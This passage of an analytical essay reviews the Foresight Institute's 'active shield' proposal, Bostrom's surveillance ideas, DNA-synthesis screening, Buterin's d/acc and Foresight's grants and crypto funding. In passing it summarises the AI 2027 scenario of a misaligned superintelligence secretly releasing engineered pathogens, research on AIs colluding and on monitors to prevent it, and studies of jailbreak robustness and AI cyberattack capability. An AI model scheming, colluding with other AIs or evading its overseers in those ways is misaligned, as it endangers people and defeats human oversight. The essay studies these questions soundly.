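His main thought experiment begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose Szilard had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Explaining to them why they should stay silent would have spread it further. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal. Many cities would have been destroyed, even though almost nobody wanted to destroy one.

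In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom attributes this to luck. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom concludes that a general defense would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above the state level. In his most extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if a few great cities had already been destroyed.

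He does not recommend building this system. He acknowledges that it could protect despots and that a world government could be a single point of failure. But he argues that people must weigh these dangers against the chance that the world is vulnerable.

### How would a multipolar active shield work?

*Gaming the Future* tries to avoid both traps with an *active shield*, a system that automatically detects and stops dangerous uses of technology, much as white blood cells respond to threats in the body. Many parties would run the shield and watch one another, and if one part went rogue, the rest would need enough force to stop it. For example, ten countries might run a shield that monitors machines able to make dangerous materials.

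1. *Monitoring.* Sensors record what each machine does and encrypt the record. Software checks the record without showing it to anyone, and reveals information only if it meets criteria that the countries agreed on beforehand.
2. *Detection.* Scientists in all ten countries share what they know about new dangers and help decide what should trigger an alarm.
3. *Enforcement.* After an alarm, robots stop the activity under published rules. If one country's robots use force without a valid alarm, the other nine countries act against them.

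#### Searching without looking

The chapter borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb also sees everything else in it. If the officer has a bomb-sniffing dog, the bag can stay shut unless the dog barks. The more accurate the dog is, the less the officer learns about innocent people.

Software can do something similar. When someone robs three banks, police may want to know whose phone was near all of them. They have traditionally collected tens of thousands of phone records and looked for matches. Garfinkel describes a cryptographic search that gives them only the names that appear in the records for all three banks.

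"Gaming the Future" cites ThinThread, a prototype from the US National Security Agency (NSA), as a historical precedent. William Binney, then a senior NSA official, tried to build a system that would decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with a serious crime. The agency canceled it and eventually used a system without these protections. ThinThread is some evidence that engineers can design such safeguards, but also that a powerful agency may not want them.

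The novelist David Brin has proposed the opposite approach, in which everyone can see what everyone else does in public. *Gaming the Future* rejects this because it would destroy privacy and give an advantage to whoever could best analyze the recordings.

#### Shared detection and open enforcement

For detection, the authors favor the writer Robert Reid's proposal that scientists around the world maintain public "weather maps" of dangerous pathogens. They also hope engineers can simulate advanced nanotechnology long before anyone can build it, which would give defenders time to prepare.

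"Gaming the Future" calls its approach to enforcement "Open Arms" because every party could inspect the design. As a first step, it proposes putting a recorder in every machine able to kill people and publishing the footage after a delay, which could be as long as 20 years if governments won't accept a shorter one.

*Gaming the Future* offers Ethereum as its closest model for the shield, because Ethereum's many computers check one another's work. They can do this by repeating the same calculation on the same data, but a computer in Brazil cannot repeat what a sensor in Norway saw. If all ten countries used the same rules, they would also share any mistakes in those rules, so the shield could become a single point of failure.

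### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the shield monitors 100 million capable people, ten of whom plan an attack each year. Each year it flags 99.9% of the plotters and 0.1% of the innocent people. Even at that accuracy, it raises about 100,000 false alarms and ten real ones, so only about one alarm in 10,000 is real.

| Innocent people flagged per year | False alarms | False alarms per plotter |
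|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 100 |

Even in the last row, the ratio is no better than the one Bostrom thinks a terrified public would accept. To reach that ratio while checking each person once a day, the software could make no more than one false accusation in about 36 million checks.

Human inspectors could review the alarms. If they cleared 99% of the innocent people, 1,000 of the 100,000 false alarms would remain. But if they also cleared 1% of the real plotters, the yearly risk of a successful attack would rise from 1% to about 10%.

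A false alarm does far more harm if it sends an armed robot than if it leads to a phone call. It also exposes an innocent person's data, so how well encryption protects privacy depends on how accurate the detector is.

### Dishonest sensors and silent leaks

Cryptography can show that software processed a sensor's data correctly, but not that the data was accurate. Blockchain developers call this the *oracle problem*. Plotters have a strong reason to tamper with sensors from the start, so the Foresight Institute seems too optimistic in suggesting that the problem becomes pressing only after people have solved all the others.

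Detection is difficult even without tampering. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. The shield would have to recognize such material before anyone had seized it, inside millions of buildings. *Gaming the Future* concedes that homes might no longer be "privacy fortresses".

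Leaks may be an even harder problem, because an insider can copy private data without any visible sign, while an attack by one country's robots would be visible to the other nine. The proposal acknowledges that the shield would have to hide what it observes and also prove that it isn't leaking any of it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an agreed program ran correctly, but not that nobody attached a second wire to the camera to copy its feed. A country with secret access to the data could blackmail officials in the other nine and quietly disable the checks on itself.

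### Who would deploy it first?

"Gaming the Future" repeats the 2017 call for everyone to deploy the shield at the same time, and still has "no simple answer" to the danger that fear of being second could provoke a first strike.

They also point out that a country able to deploy a shield with privacy protections could deploy an equally powerful one without them. A balanced world would require the United States and China to give up considerable military power, and the chapter gives neither country much reason to agree. The chapter expresses hope that defense pacts and trade will push governments toward cooperation. It cites British merchants who lost business during the conflict with the American colonies and were among the strongest supporters of peace, but Britain fought the war anyway.

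*Gaming the Future* admits a fear that the shield is itself "a permanent military takeover". It still supports trying to build the shield, because it expects automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive anyway, probably with weaker controls. This is a good argument for controlling the surveillance that governments already carry out, but a weaker one for adding robotic enforcement, which would make any takeover harder to reverse.

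Bostrom notes that waiting to build such a surveillance system is risky, because it would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused, but acknowledges that even an unused system could make oppression more likely.

### Does more investment favor the defender?

The need for such drastic measures depends partly on what happens as attackers and defenders both spend more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe studied simple models of invasions and searches for software flaws. In both, equal growth on each side first helped the attacker and later the defender. They call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

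In one version of their invasion model, a border has ten crossings, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from each side. Each defender can stop two attackers. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers fill as many crossings as they can.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each crossing | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
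| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps that attackers can exploit. Once there are 500 defenders at every crossing, nobody gets through.

This result is less comforting when a single successful attacker can cause mass destruction. If each attacker carried a contagious disease, reducing the number who got through from 1,200 to 800 would achieve very little. Defenders would be safe only after covering every crossing. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense follows the pattern they describe, though they think defense against drone swarms may.

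People defending against biological threats also have to decide what to guard. Nobody can list every way to make a dangerous pathogen, but pathogens spread between people by only a few routes, such as air, water and touch. Guarding those routes may be easier than watching every laboratory.

The blog post *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that defense has usually had the advantage, since most times and places have been peaceful. A reply to a similar argument, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure this balance. For example, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, yet nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, partly because states fear retaliation, a threat that does not deter someone who is willing to die.

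### Biological defense in 2026

#### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is like a modest active shield whose only means of enforcement is refusing to sell.

In January, the advocacy group ARI (2026) noted that American companies had no duty to screen orders. In tests, several had filled worrying orders without asking the customer any questions.

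The US government tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which have to check both orders and customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The biologist Drew Endy called the change real progress, but said the agency responsible for much of the work might not get enough money to do it.

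The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with legislation already drafted. One candidate is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which two senators introduced in January 2026. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, also titled *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists mandatory screening, audits and fines of up to $750,000. Sellers would also have to support a way to detect suspicious patterns across companies while protecting customers' privacy, which is close to the encrypted detection the book proposes. But the bill calls screening only a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system.

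American rules could also spread without a treaty. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt them to keep access to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

Even ambitious targets fall well short of 99.9%. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of companies screened and 90% of those succeeded, 72% of all companies would stop a dangerous order, and an attacker who chose a company at random would have a 28% chance of getting past this step.

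Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which companies are careless. This conflicts with the book's preference for openness, because publishing every detail of a defense helps attackers as well as honest reviewers.

Buying DNA is only one step in an attack, so other barriers can add protection. Three independent barriers that each stopped 90% of attempts would together stop 99.9%, but in practice someone skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 quotes, considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

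#### Slowing the spread

Cleaning the air protects people even when no one has identified the attacker. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* recommends filters, ultraviolet light, wastewater testing to detect outbreaks early, and rapid vaccine development. It presents these mostly as promising ideas, not as measures proven to work against a deliberate pandemic.

Suppose each infected person infects three others every five days. Starting from one case, the twentieth round of infections would in theory reach 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion people, after 100 days. If cleaner air halved the number each person infects to 1.5, the twentieth round would contain only about 3,300. If masks and early isolation cut that number by another 40%, to 0.9, the outbreak would die out. Real outbreaks are less regular, but slowing one early gives researchers time to produce a vaccine.

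AI could help with much of this work, for example by speeding up vaccine design. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats AI creates.

### Is the shield still voluntary?

*Gaming the Future* can justify stopping an attack, because the attacker has already broken the rule against force. But monitoring has to start before any attack and include people who have done nothing wrong. It also has to include people who refuse to be monitored, because a plotter could work in any laboratory the shield did not cover.

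Most people might prefer being watched to facing near-certain disaster, but surveillance would still not be Pareto-preferred if even one person valued privacy more than the added safety. Paying the objectors would not solve this, because each of them could demand a fortune for agreeing. They would be in the same position as Chloe, who could hold out for most of the gain from her neighbors' deal, except that the whole world's safety would be at stake.

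Bostrom accepts this consequence. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, he thinks other states would have grounds for complaint against any state that refused to monitor its citizens, even if it refused in order to protect their privacy. The ten countries in the example would face the same choice if an eleventh refused to join. They could leave a gap in the shield or force the eleventh country to accept it. If they used force, they would be acting much like a world government run by a committee.

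Foresight Institute also points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists upheld a voluntary pause on some genetic engineering until they had agreed on precautions. It suggests that if 99% of people follow voluntary safety rules, the rest of civilization can deal with the other 1%. That may work for accidents a society can survive. But 1% of 100 million capable people is a million people, and in the "small kills all" trap, any one of them could cause mass destruction.

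A society based on voluntary cooperation can therefore tolerate dangerous people only while it can survive what they do. Measures such as clean air and fast vaccines reduce the damage from an attack that gets through. If the worst attack killed thousands of people instead of billions, defenders would not need to stop 99.9% of attempts, and governments would have a much weaker case for watching everyone. Building codes might still have to require clean air, because many owners may not pay for it when it also protects people who pay nothing, but a ventilation rule restricts freedom far less than a sensor in every home.

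## How is the program connected to defensive accelerationism and cryptocurrency money?

Clean air and fast vaccines are also central to *defensive accelerationism*, or d/acc, a proposal by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. In 2024, Duettmann recommended *Gaming the Future* as background to d/acc, though the book appeared a year before Buterin named his idea. Cryptocurrency organizations have sponsored Foresight's workshops, but the public record of who funds its AI grants is incomplete.

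### What does d/acc propose?

In October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising faster technological progress. Buterin responded on his website with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that technology has made life much better, but argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up. He favors those that make defense easier, because people can then protect themselves without a powerful ruler. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and govern itself locally.

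Buterin divides defense into four fields.

| Field | Threats | Examples of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Invasions and disasters | Robust power and internet supplies |
| Biological | Pandemics | Air filters, wastewater testing, vaccines |
| Cyber | Break-ins and theft | Secure hardware, formal verification, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Community Notes, prediction markets |

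He separates the last two because nearly everyone can agree that a hacker is an attacker, but people often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with this by showing a correction only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so no editor has to decide who is right.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin stresses that defense should not depend on giving more power to central authorities. A city that wants to prevent outbreaks, for example, could put cameras in every laboratory or filters in every school. Both might save lives, but whoever controls the cameras could also use them to watch political opponents, while filters give nobody that power. By this standard, the book's active shield is a doubtful kind of defense, even with many parties running it.

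Buterin also considers what to do if superintelligence arrives before the defenses are ready. He first suggests making the people who use, deploy or develop AI systems legally liable for the harm those systems cause. If that is not enough, he would consider cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to gain time.

To make such a cut possible, manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. One approval would cover every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down a rival's computers while sparing an ally's. The scheme would still give a few institutions the kind of power that *Gaming the Future* warns against. It would also work only if manufacturers had installed the chips before the emergency.

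In January 2026, Buterin announced that he had set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $45 million. He intended it for open technology that users can verify, including secure hardware and operating systems, which are close to the priorities of *Gaming the Future*.

### Would the defenses work?

Many defensive tools can also help attackers. A program that finds flaws for developers to fix will find the same flaws for a thief. Other tools can help an oppressive government. At Foresight's 2023 workshop, a group working on ways to detect collusion among AIs acknowledged that its detectors could be used for surveillance.

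Buterin's test is whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers overall, so a tool can pass even if some attackers use it. But a program that finds software flaws could help defenders of browsers, which get fixes quickly, while helping attackers of hospital equipment, which gets them slowly.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, poses a more basic challenge. In one of its endings, a misaligned superintelligence secretly infects most of humanity with engineered pathogens and then triggers them. Buterin answered in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives the attacker extraordinary technology while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He expects a world with such advanced biology to also have much better air filtering, detection and medicine. He thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in software too, because they can use AI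 to remove bugs from their own code.

This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it shows only that good defenses would be possible. Somebody still has to pay for the filters and install them in millions of buildings. Defenders also need AIs that are loyal to them. Buterin accepts that defense takes time and supports slowing the development of superintelligence.

### Buterin's doubts about many AIs

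Buterin is less confident than the book that many AIs would keep one another in check. In *My techno-optimism*, he draws on Ethereum's attempts to prevent concentration. As with the supermarket with five developers' models, the network is less likely to fail completely if its operators run several independently written programs. More than 70% of the network once relied on a program called Prysm, and its share fell below 45% only after people in the community worked to reduce it.

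He concludes that even a community devoted to decentralization has to keep working at it. If one AI improved itself rapidly, people might no longer be strong enough to restore the balance. And if a balance among superintelligent AIs did last, he fears people would live as pets.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of d/acc, would prefer people and AI to work together more and more closely, eventually through brain-computer interfaces. Foresight also funds work on such interfaces. But Buterin is closer to the book's critics on the central question of whether a multipolar world would be stable.

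### How strong is the link to Foresight?

Foresight's strategy predates d/acc. Peterson and colleagues proposed decentralized defenses in 2017, and Foresight launched its AI grants in August 2023, three months before Buterin's essay. Duettmann and colleagues describe grant areas that invite work from a "differential technology development perspective". Bostrom had introduced this idea, of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, about two decades earlier. Foresight and Buterin may have similar strategies partly because both borrowed from him.

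Two of the people Buterin thanks for comments on his essay also have ties to Foresight. Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs, spoke at Foresight's 2022 workshop about using cryptocurrency to pay for projects that benefit everyone. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is a donor to Foresight.

Foresight later adopted the d/acc label, both in Duettmann's recommendation and in *AI Pathways* (2025), where its Existential Hope program published a scenario of a d/acc future. The two projects share some people and a donor, and have shared a vocabulary since 2024. None of this is evidence that Buterin directs Foresight's work or that the book shaped his essay.

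### What came out of the workshops?

Foresight has held meetings on AI strategy since 2017 and annual workshops on cryptography, security and AI since 2022. The first workshop took its themes from *Gaming the Future*. Duettmann and King list at least 16 participants from blockchain companies and foundations, such as Worldcoin and Protocol Labs, but only three from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The participants proposed seven projects. One group wanted a prediction market on which of today's research will be valued by experts in a hundred years, and estimated that it would cost $5 million to set up and $100 million to use for hiring. Another group suggested making collective decisions by having each person put a dollar value on the outcome they want. Its members knew a couple who had used this method for more than a decade.

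At least two of the seven proposals led to something lasting. Miller's group suggested a prize for software in which the easy action is also the secure one, such as the file window that gives Maya's sorting program access only to the file she chooses. The group budgeted $10,000 a year for five years, plus $5,000 for expenses. Foresight Institute's *Foresight AI safety grant computer security prize launch* announced it as the Norm Hardy Prize, named after the programmer who described the "confused deputy".

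The other was the Windfall Trust, which would hold assets for all of humanity if AI companies made enormous profits and gave part of them away. It would pay the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income. A legal structure for the trust would not force any company to contribute, but it could make a promise to share profits easier to keep. By 2026, the Windfall Trust was receiving grants of its own.

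A third group wanted to use zero-knowledge proofs to check AI models without revealing them, and expected the first stage to take 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's FlashProve now does this for a very large model, but the proofs still take far more computation than running the model. The group chose a useful problem but probably underestimated how hard it would be at that scale.

#### Collusion and cyber defense

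At the 2023 workshop, held at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, participants voted for the most promising projects. The winners were a system for mapping arguments, a private AI assistant, and research on preventing collusion between AIs. The collusion group wanted to simulate markets in which AIs had private channels or lasting identities, to see which conditions encouraged them to collude. It also proposed giving the AIs different goals, replacing some of them regularly, and adding others to supervise.

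Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) describes the next workshop, which had 60 participants. The mix of participants had changed considerably. About five came from blockchain organizations, four from OpenAI and Anthropic, and many more from AI safety groups.

Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, explained that a simple way to make a model's weights harder to steal is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights take up two terabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, copying them all would take 200 days. A thief would have to go unnoticed that whole time, while employees could still send out ordinary results.

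Warr also joined a group on "differential cyber defense", which proposed using AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. This is the workshop project that most resembles d/acc. AI companies have since done such work on a far larger scale for their own reasons, so the workshop deserves credit for identifying the opportunity early but not for the results.

Another group proposed a much less decentralized approach, with an international computing center for the riskiest AI models and a global standards-setting institution modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Foresight evidently does not require workshop participants to accept the book's distrust of central authority.

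### Where did the grants go?

The first grants covered neurotechnology, security and cryptography, and safe multipolar AI. In an appeal for more money, the Foresight Institute said it had given 10 projects a total of $440,000, though it thought they could have used $2.4 million. It had also turned down 12 other applications that it considered worth funding.

Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* announced a fourth funding area in late 2024, using AI to automate research and forecasting. The security area now explicitly invited work on the principle of least authority and systems inspired by seL4, so the grants directly support the technical program of *Gaming the Future*.

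Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) gives the largest published budget, while a later call for proposals, reproduced by the grant directory Granted AI, gives a smaller one.

| Published figure | Money per year | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|
| First grants, from August 2023 | About $1 million | $44,000 on average |
| Late 2024 | $1.5–2 million | Not stated |
| May 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
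| Later call for proposals | About $3 million | $10,000–100,000 |

These figures may cover different sets of programs, so the last row may not mean that Foresight cut its spending. Even the largest budget is small for AI research. ARIA has nearly £50 million for a single program on secure deals between agents.

#### Three funded projects

Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI received a grant to study how much computing power an attacker needs to defeat an AI model's safeguards. Nikolaus Howe, Gleave and colleagues later published *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) on this question. Training models to resist attacks helped, but for every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. The trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage as models get larger. These findings are useful evidence for both Foresight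 and d/acc, though less encouraging about the near future than supporters of either would like.

Esben Kran of Apart Research received money to test whether language models could carry out cyberattacks. A team including Kran then published the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark* (2024), a set of 15 realistic challenges. The best models of the time could already perform some offensive tasks, such as scouting a network and exploiting a weakness. Later models have far surpassed them, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. A public test like this is also dual-use, because an attacker can use it to choose a model.

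The third project was a workshop in Austin on the boundaries between agents. A good mathematical definition of a boundary could help with one of the book's hardest problems, deciding when one party is interfering with another. The 13 researchers produced ideas for further work, a possible definition of "boundary protocols" and plans for a second workshop. These are reasonable results for a small grant, but they are still far from a rule that software could enforce.

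Foresight does not deserve all the credit for the two papers. FAR.AI, for example, was recommended for about $3.1 million from Tallinn in the first half of 2023 alone, seven times the total of Foresight's first 10 grants.

### The map and the hubs

Foresight also tries to help other funders find projects. Its Secure Multipolar AI Tech Tree is an interactive map that starts from five goals.

- A cooperative ecosystem of AIs
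- Collaboration that protects privacy
- Secure and robust AI
- AI that outsiders can inspect and verify
- Aligned AI agents

According to Coordination Network's *Foresight Tech Trees*, the map connects each goal to the abilities it requires, the obstacles, and the organizations working on them. The map includes aligned agents, so Foresight's practical program is more cautious than the book, which argues that people need not worry about AIs' goals in a world of voluntary cooperation.

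More recently, Foresight opened hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer researchers grants, office space and computing. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invited proposals until 31 October 2026, with typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000, and strongly favors people who will work at the hubs in person. Reviews take about three months, so this round has no results yet.

The call has three parts. The first covers computers that individuals or communities physically own. The second covers coordination and accountability, including insurance against harm from AI, and the third covers AI-driven research in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology.

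The first part responds directly to the concentration of computing power, but its scale is tiny. If Foresight spent $3 million on AI chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 100, while Google had the equivalent of about 5 million at the end of 2025. Local computers can give a researcher privacy and independence from a cloud company, but they cannot create a balance of power unless governments or much richer donors copy the idea.

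### Who pays?

Most of the first grant money came from a recurring donation of about $1 million a year. Foresight does not name the donor in its appeal. The best public record of other gifts is the list kept by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for wealthy donors to make.

| Year | Tallinn to Foresight | Moskovitz to Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $80,000 | – |
| 2024 | $51,000 | – |
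| 2025 | $175,000 | – |
| 2026 | $769,000 | $51,000 |

Tallinn also pledged up to $293,000 more in 2026 if Foresight raised money elsewhere. Excluding that pledge, his recommended gifts total $1,075,000, most of it from 2026. Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, so his gift is not cryptocurrency money.

It is less clear how much of Tallinn's wealth came from cryptocurrency. He first became wealthy through Skype, but he tied his giving to the price of ether. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, he explained that he had promised to give each year at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. That price was $2,100 in 2024, so his minimum was $42 million, and he gave $51 million.

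Foresight's clearest source of cryptocurrency money is workshop sponsorship. Agoric and the Filecoin Foundation sponsored the 2023 and 2024 workshops, and Protocol Labs and Subspace Network joined them in 2024. The sponsors helped junior researchers attend, but the workshop reports give no amounts.

#### Other cryptocurrency donors

Cryptocurrency wealth has mattered more to AI safety as a whole. In 2021, the creators of several joke currencies sent Buterin huge amounts of their coins as a publicity stunt, expecting him never to sell. He gave many of them away. His largest gift to an organization working on AI risk went to the Future of Life Institute, which valued it at about $665 million. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* also lists a gift of 1,050 ether to MIRI, worth roughly $4 million at the time.

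Some of this wealth reached other groups indirectly. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute gave $162,000 to the research group AI Impacts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency companies Ripple and Stellar, gave about $1 million through the same fund in 2020 and 2021. That included $250,000 for a collaboration with an AI safety center at Berkeley, though some of his other gifts were unrelated to AI.

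Funding from cryptocurrency can disappear quickly. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which relied on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, promised more than $100 million to AI safety and other causes. The exchange collapsed that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. Organizations that depend on cryptocurrency donors need reserves and other sources of income.

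### Do the sponsors have a conflict of interest?

Miller has chaired Foresight workshops while working as chief scientist at Agoric, which promotes smart contracts as a way to make cooperation safe. Agoric sponsored the 2024 workshop, where Dean Tribble, also of Agoric, spoke about why AIs need smart contracts. Agoric's and Filecoin's networks have their own currencies, which could gain value if AI agents used them. Buterin, who recommends blockchains among other technologies, also holds a great deal of ether.

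Foresight discloses these affiliations, and people who know a technology well often have a stake in it. But they may overlook cheaper alternatives. For example, two companies that trust the same auditor may need only an ordinary database. Kate Sills, who once worked at Agoric, argued at the 2022 workshop that blockchains are expensive and that a central service could reliably record when someone created a document, provided that customers could switch to a competitor.

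The grants offer some reassurance that the program isn't designed only to promote its sponsors' products. The 2024 workshop report describes 11 projects on security and multipolar AI, and none of them is developing a cryptocurrency. One grant went to Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich to find new attacks on cryptographic schemes for protecting AI, which a purely promotional program would be unlikely to fund.

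The donors' defenders can also point out that the money supported neglected work. In 2023, few funders specialized in both cryptography and multipolar AI, and Foresight had more good applications than it could fund. But Foresight judged the applications itself, and its sponsors' interests could influence which neglected problems it notices.

The field is also attracting more money now. Evan Miyazono was at Protocol Labs when he attended Foresight's first two workshops. By the third, he was at Atlas Computing, a nonprofit he founded to work on provable safety. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn and Moskovitz give Atlas Computing about $2.8 million, more than three times what it recommended they give Foresight. As more funders enter the field, its neglect becomes a weaker reason to accept money from companies with a stake in the results. Foresight could reduce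 this concern by publishing the size of each sponsorship and asking reviewers who hold no cryptocurrency to judge proposals that involve blockchains.
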